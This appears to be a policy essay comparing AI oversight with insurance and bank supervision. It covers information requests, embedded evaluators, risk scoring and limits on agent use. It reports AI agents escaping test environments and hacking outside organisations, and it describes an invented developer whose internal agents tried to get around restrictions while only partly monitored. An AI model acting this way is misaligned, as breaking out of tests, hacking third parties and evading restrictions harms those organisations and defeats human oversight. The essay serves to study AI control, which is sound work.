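The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before August and thought it now expected companies to be ready. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. TIC's en la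 Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that one set of questions covered safety and another, aimed especially at companies that had avoided the voluntary talks, covered copyright and transparency.

By then, two incidents had become more urgent for the AI Office. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model hacked three other organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control and reminded them that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them.

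The AI Office then requested information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk writes that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

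In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Office has quickly used its mildest formal power, but the Commission has not yet announced a fine or withdrawn a model under these rules.

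Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code supports that view, since its signatories accept that they should manage systemic risks throughout development, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law to activities that the Act exempts.

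The Commission may be able to avoid part of this dispute. Under the code, events such as a serious incident or a near miss can require a developer to update its report, even if they involved only a similar model. If OpenAI or Anthropic was selling a similar model in the EU, the Commission could ask whether the company had revised its case that the risks were acceptable. The Commission would then be examining the report on a product already on the market, so it would not have to prove that the Act covers the test in which the agents escaped.

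## Which steps an AI regulator could take

The Commission can ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether they have revised their risk reports, but it also needs a way to check their answers. An insurance supervisor can compare a company's answers with years of its figures and with competitors' confidential reports, and it can send inspectors. An AI regulator that wanted to work the same way would have to obtain similar records and powers, or find substitutes for them, at each step.

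Most people who draw lessons for AI from finance look at banks, whose supervisors have much the same tools as those of insurers. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as a combination of strong powers to gather information and wide discretion to act on it. Under this proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. That would give an AI regulator something like an insurance licence to withdraw. For now, regulators have to manage with less:

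| Step | What makes it work in insurance | What AI regulators have | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Standard figures, old forecasts, competitors' reports | Reports that developers write themselves | Outside tests, and the same questions to every developer |
| Dialogue | Expert staff, and the prospect of an order | Formal questions in the EU, voluntary contact in the UK | Evaluators who work inside the developer |
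| Rating and planning | Many insurers, whose risks mostly change slowly | A few developers, whose models change within months | A yearly plan for each company, plus reviews after major events |
| Governance orders | A legal power to order repairs | No clear power to order a new assessment | The developer's own rules, audits and published recommendations |
| Capital add-on | A requirement in euros that the supervisor can raise | No comparable number | Limits on a model's use that loosen as the developer fixes the fault |

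### Reading the self-assessment

If Insurer A overstates its own funds, its assets or liabilities must also be misstated, and an auditor may find the error. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal to adapt bank rules to AI, Mehta (2026) points out that a model's capabilities have no accounting identity to audit. To check a developer's claim that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, the regulator therefore needs observations that the developer did not make.

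Public institutes and private evaluators can supply some of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release through an API, which lets them send requests to a model but not see the systems around it. Such a test can contradict a developer's claim about what the model can do, but it reveals little about how well the company controls it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the final version reaches any outside tester.

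Two recent investigations went further. In March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had hacked Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Given these limits, a regulator should give the Anthropic result more weight, even though both investigations took place inside the companies.

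Mehta suggests a way to do this weighting. The regulator would add up the hours that experts spend attacking a model, after multiplying them by one factor for the experts' independence and another for their access:

counted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Counted hours are the hours spent testing a model, multiplied by an access factor and an independence factor. The access factor is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for an ordinary API. Suppose fully independent evaluators spend 500 hours on a model through an API, and the developer's own staff spend 300 hours with full access, but the regulator sets the staff's independence at 0.5. The independent evaluators' work counts as 100 hours and the staff's as 150, so the model has 250 counted hours rather than 800. Mehta calls the access factors placeholders, and even a correct total would measure effort, not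 safety. It would still help regulators spot models that have had little testing.

Incident reports also come from the developer, but a company hacked by an AI agent has its own records, which the regulator can compare with the developer's account. An incident at one developer can also show the regulator what to ask the others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic ran this search without being ordered to, but a regulator could ask every developer to do the same and compare the results, much as EIOPA compared climate analyses across insurers.

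The AI Office could also copy the Irish check of old forecasts by comparing when developers expected to reach their next risk tier with when they did. If a company predicted 18 months and took five, its other estimates deserve less trust. Comparing developers with one another is harder, because there are few of them and they may rely on the same tests. If eight companies all report that a danger is remote, they could all be making the same mistake.

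### Questions and dialogue

Insurer A's managers answer awkward questions partly because they know an inspection or an order could follow, and partly because the supervisors asking them understand insurance. The EU has the formal powers for this step but lacks staff. The UK's AI Security Institute has the staff, but it cannot compel companies to answer.

Wills would let supervisors read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at every level. Talking to junior employees is probably more useful at an AI developer than at an insurer, because so little of a developer's important information is in standard figures. For example, an engineer who reads alerts about misbehaving agents knows how many alerts nobody has time to open, but the head of policy may not.

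Where a regulator cannot get this access, evaluators who work inside the developer are the closest substitute. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), reports that this work had begun by November. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

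These evaluators are not regulators, and their findings may never reach one. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether the missing parts affected their conclusions. A regulator with a small staff could then use the reports as a starting point for its own questions.

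### Ratings and a yearly plan

Insurance supervisors rate companies because they have too many to watch closely. A regulator with ten developers would probably put nearly all of them in the highest impact class, so the rating would not help it choose which to watch most closely. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This fits the insurance practice of writing one plan per company, but the regulator would still have to decide which of a developer's systems to examine.

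It could rate those systems instead. Mehta estimates how much damage a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could do by multiplying three things:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most independent or most widely used system in the industry. Suppose a developer trained a chat assistant with 5 × 10^25 operations and gives it an autonomy of 0.2 and a reach of 0.8. Multiplying the three numbers gives 8 × 10^24. An unreleased model with 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.1 scores 9 × 10^24. The unreleased model would therefore come first in the plan.

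These inputs are rough guesses, and reach can change in minutes if an agent escapes from its test environment. Mehta would set a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models because a company can quickly connect an isolated model to other systems.

The yearly cycle fits AI less well. Insurer A's riverside homes will still be there next year, but a developer may have replaced its main model several times by then. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. If a regulator reviewed the company every April, its next review would have come 11 months after the engineers first noticed the traffic.

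Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a new generation of models and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose building takes three months and checking takes four. One team would finish three reviews a year while the company produced four models, so the backlog would grow by one model every year. A second team would clear it, so the problem is partly one of funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the gap as a warning and not as proof of danger, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it is.

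An annual plan suits the things at a developer that change slowly, such as who can stop a training run, whether the board sees bad test results, and what happens to an employee who raises an alarm. For the models themselves, the regulator needs reviews triggered by events, such as a serious incident, a new model or a large increase in what internal agents are allowed to do. Solvency II similarly requires an insurer to repeat its ORSA after a significant change in its risk profile, though such changes would be routine at an AI developer.

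Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment, with periodic reviews only as a stopgap. That may be realistic for evaluators who work inside the company, but a public regulator with a few dozen staff would probably have to combine an annual plan with reviews after events.

### Orders to fix governance

The supervisor could order Insurer A to correct its addresses and redo its ORSA. An AI regulator that finds a careless assessment has, at best, a disputed power to demand a new one, but it can do more with the developer's own rules.

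A developer's safety framework resembles Insurer A's floor of 130% because the company chose the rule itself. A regulator can therefore ask why the company broke it without imposing anyone else's judgement. Both rules are also weak in the same way, because the company can change them. According to Mehta, a 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy replaced earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports. A regulator without power over a framework's content could at least ask why the company changed it and publish the old and new versions side by side.

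Audits can establish whether a company follows its framework. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law. Auditors cannot order repairs either, so someone else must be responsible for acting on their findings. The same paper recommends that a senior employee formally answer for the company's response, and that serious unresolved problems go to the board or a comparable body, and ultimately to a government. The developer would also publish which recommendations it intends to follow and report on its progress. This would resemble the list of orders that Insurer A received, with deadlines and checks, except that the developer would not be compelled to follow the recommendations.

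The regulator can also ask who can stop a training run or shut down agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, and evidence that someone has used or tested this power. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A developer can report that number without revealing anything about its technology. Insurance supervisors also look for changed decisions when they ask which decision the board made differently because of the ORSA.

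### Substitutes for the capital add-on

Insurer A's €24 million add-on equals the gap the supervisor measured. It protects policyholders until the gap closes, and then the supervisor removes it. But an AI developer has no SCR to add to, and nobody can calculate a one-in-200-year loss of control over an AI system.

Mehta's proposal is the closest published equivalent. It would tie "safety buffers" to scores like those above, so that riskier models used inside a company face tighter controls. These include isolation from networks, fewer tools, slower rollout and compulsory audits. The controls would tighten when capabilities rise quickly and relax in calmer periods. Because they would apply to every developer by formula, they resemble the SCR itself more than an add-on, which corrects the requirement for one company. But a regulator could impose the same controls on one developer for one fault.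 The table compares them with other possible measures:

| Measure | Can the regulator size it to the fault? | When could it end? | Does it protect people in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards or wider safety margins | Roughly | When a sound assessment supports the normal margin | Yes, if the safeguards work |
| Limits on deployment or internal use | Yes, by users, tools or access | In stages, as the developer fixes the fault | Yes |
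| More frequent reporting | Yes, but it measures attention and not risk | After several good reports | Only by revealing problems sooner |
| Outside audits | By scope | When the auditors confirm the repair | Not until someone acts on the findings |
| Financial security for damages | In euros, but with little basis for the amount | When the fault ends | It pays victims but may prevent little |

A wider margin works best when the developer has already set a threshold. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model can complete 50% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack. A regulator that distrusts the tests could lower the threshold to 30% until the company repeats them properly. The regulator would have to use judgement to decide how far to lower it, as insurance supervisors do when they set a governance add-on, because nobody knows how much more dangerous a model is at 50%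 than at 30%.

Limits on a model's use are the closest equivalent to a capital add-on. The regulator can restrict a model to fewer customers, remove its internet access or keep it out of the most sensitive work, and can lift each restriction separately. A crude form of this measure is already in use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer that does not know the criteria cannot tell what to fix. AI regulators could instead tell developers how to get each restriction lifted, as the supervisor's decision does for Insurer A's add-on, even though they cannot copy the way supervisors calculate add-ons.

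More frequent reports are easy to impose, but someone has to read them. With ten developers, moving from quarterly to monthly reports raises the total from 40 to 120 a year. Audits need less of the regulator's time, but developers usually pay for them. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), therefore asks developers to use evaluators that they do not own, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. Even honest auditors may struggle, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

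Financial security, such as compulsory insurance or money set aside for victims, looks most like capital. A developer may be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and so have less reason to be careful, because it would lose only what it owns. Financial security would also address this problem, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers at length.

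The amount of the add-on would be hard to set. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists, among its tests of whether a risk is insurable, that someone can assess its probability and severity. Suppose a fault in a developer's controls raises the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points. The fault then adds between €10 million and €1 billion a year to the expected cost, and an add-on with a range that wide would not survive a court challenge. Requiring security for the full €100 billion would avoid the guess about probability, but few companies could provide it, and the amount would no longer depend on the fault.

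Insurers may not be ready to take on this risk either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that existing cyber and liability policies already cover most of the risk from AI agents without pricing it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five surveyed businesses said it had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. Insurance supervisors could reasonably ask about this gap when they read ORSA reports, because a large AI accident could hit many insurers at once.

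Insurers also differ from AI developers in that they owe their customers money. More capital therefore directly protects what an insurer's customers were promised, but it cannot do the same for people killed with a model's help.

### Developer B leaves out its own agents

Developer B is an invented company. Its regulator can request information and publish findings, but cannot fine the company or order it to do anything.

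The company's self-assessment spends 90 pages on what customers might do with its newest model. It does not mention the 5,000 AI agents that write code and run experiments inside the company, many of them on a more capable model that is not yet for sale. The omission is easy to miss, because everything in the report is accurate. The regulator notices it because two competitors include a chapter on internal agents and because Developer B's recruitment page boasts that agents write most of its code. It sends five questions:

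- What can the agents reach, including the internet and the computers that train new models?
- How much of their activity does the company monitor?
- How many alerts did the monitoring produce last quarter, and how many did a person read?
- Who can shut the agents down, and has anyone ever done so?
- Why did the self-assessment leave them out?

Developer B answers that it monitors 3,500 of the 5,000 agents. There were 400 alerts last quarter, and staff read 100 of them and found six real attempts to get around a restriction. The developer left the agents out because it thought the assessment was about products.

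If the unread alerts were like the others, about 18 more were real. The true number could be lower, because the staff may have read the most worrying alerts first, or higher, because 1,500 agents produce no alerts. Either way, the regulator can see that the assessment is incomplete.

The regulator now plans to question Developer B every three months instead of every six, and it sends the same five questions to every other developer. It also recommends that the company monitor all the agents within four months, read every alert within two days, let someone outside the engineering team stop the agents, and submit a new assessment. The company has three weeks to correct errors and point out details that would help an attacker.

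The regulator then publishes its findings. It states that the assessment omitted internal agents and that the company monitors only some of them, but it doesn't disclose which ones are unmonitored. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed that supervisory authorities "name and shame" developers in this way, and cited the financial authorities that publish their sanctions for market abuse. Those authorities publish penalties they have already imposed, whereas the AI regulator imposes no penalty beyond publication.

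Publishing the findings may be enough to make Developer B act. A large customer might delay a contract until the new assessment is ready, or Developer B's insurer might ask about the 1,500 agents. If the company sells its model in Europe, the AI Office could use the findings to start an inquiry with stronger powers. If Developer B then did everything on the list, the regulator would publish that too and go back to asking questions twice a year.

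But if its customers stay, Developer B could announce a review and change nothing. The regulator could publish again three months later, but journalists would probably be less interested the second time. Developer B would also have received some bad publicity for disclosing its figures, which a less candid competitor would have avoided.

The power to limit Developer B to the agents it monitors would change this. The company would have to switch off 1,500 of its 5,000 agents. It could run 4,500 once its monitoring covered that many, and all 5,000 once it covered them all. The restriction would ease as the company fixed the fault, and would end without a new decision by the regulator. It would also protect outsiders better than an add-on could, but only to the extent that the monitoring works.

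### Whether dialogue can come first

Regulators could begin most of this without new powers. Wills recommends roughly this approach, in which supervisors first collect information and spread good safety practices between developers, and delay releases or revoke licences only if they later find serious risks. Many of the worst dangers are still speculative, and a regulator that does not yet understand the technology could easily order the wrong thing. METR's three weeks at Anthropic support starting this way, because the company let METR in voluntarily and the visit still uncovered weaknesses.

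Voluntary arrangements can also develop into law. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house when the country had no central bank. The clearing house inspected members that were the subject of rumours and could expel any that failed. Legislation later replaced this arrangement. Mehta hopes for a similar progression, in which a voluntary pilot tests reporting forms and measurements before a legislature makes them compulsory.

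Insurance supervisors correct most faults without a capital add-on, which seems to support the same conclusion. But insurers discuss these faults knowing that the supervisor can order repairs, raise their capital requirement or take away their licence. The rarity of add-ons therefore doesn't show that dialogue would work without these powers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it would not work for long. In their account, bank supervision depends on three things that embedded evaluators lack: pay that does not depend on the bank's goodwill, known steps for escalating a problem, and authority to act at the final step. A warning has little force if everyone knows that no order will follow. They also warn that organisations set up committees and policies for appearance and then carry on as before. Apollo Research hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*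 (2026) shares part of this concern, warning that they "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

The White House accord will test this, because its standards are voluntary. President Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it and preparing to go public.

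Wills concedes that dialogue may also make supervisors too deferential to an industry that knows more and pays much better than the government does. A regulator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access is especially at risk, because one harsh report could end its visits. Mehta suggests waiting periods before officials can join a developer, disclosure of private meetings, and enough technical staff to check companies' claims. These measures reduce the temptation to defer to developers, but the regulator would still depend on voluntary access.

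A regulator with strong powers may not use them. Switzerland's financial supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. EIOPA's surveys found that insurance supervisors were also reluctant, though less so, to impose capital add-ons.

The critics have the better argument about where regulation should end up, and Wills largely agrees, since his model includes licences and the power to revoke them. They mainly disagree about timing. It makes sense for regulators to start by asking companies questions, because this requires few resources and the answers would help a legislature design better powers. But it would be a mistake to treat companies' early cooperation, or politeness like Developer B's, as evidence that regulators will never need those powers.

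### Objections to the financial model

Some critics think finance is the wrong model whichever step the regulator takes first. The investor David Sacks says that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026). Americans associate the DMV, the office that issues driving licences, with long queues. Fortune counters that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The objection applies most directly to approval before release, which the ORSA does not involve, since an insurer keeps selling policies while the supervisor reads its report.

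Amodei has proposed something stricter in another essay. According to The Decoder, it calls for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. His example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper, combines the two approaches. It suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough, before deployment, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

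Aviation is the better example to follow for an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights. It is less useful for Developer B's agents, which were working before there was a product to inspect. Wills similarly favours supervision because it would let a government learn about new capabilities and internal uses that a company has not made public.

Mehta raises a more basic objection to his own analogy. When a bank weakens, its lenders and trading partners charge it more, which warns the supervisor. No market continuously reprices a developer's risk of losing control of its models. If the safeguards fail in banking, a central bank can lend money to stop the panic, but nobody has an equivalent for a dangerous model that has spread. Ratios and buffers for AI could therefore give false assurance, because they would look as rigorous as bank capital but lack the conditions that make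 bank capital work. Mehta proposes testing the measurements in exercises before anyone relies on them. Until then, a regulator would be safer using them to decide what to investigate than to decide that a model is safe.

The regulator could also become a danger. Mehta worries that a government might use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, or to punish companies that fall out of favour. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full paper behind Wills's argument, accepts that giving officials so much discretion is risky. It would allow supervision only where the aim matters more than that risk and no other form of regulation can achieve it, and it concludes that frontier AI meets this test.

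Insurance supervision limits that discretion by requiring written reasons, a chance for the insurer to reply, a yearly review of each add-on and access to the courts. Mehta proposes some similar protections, including judicial review and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them. These protections take time, which is a problem when an AI agent may be operating out of control on the internet. The law could let a regulator act first in such an emergency, provided that the restriction lapses within days if the regulator hasn't published its reasons.
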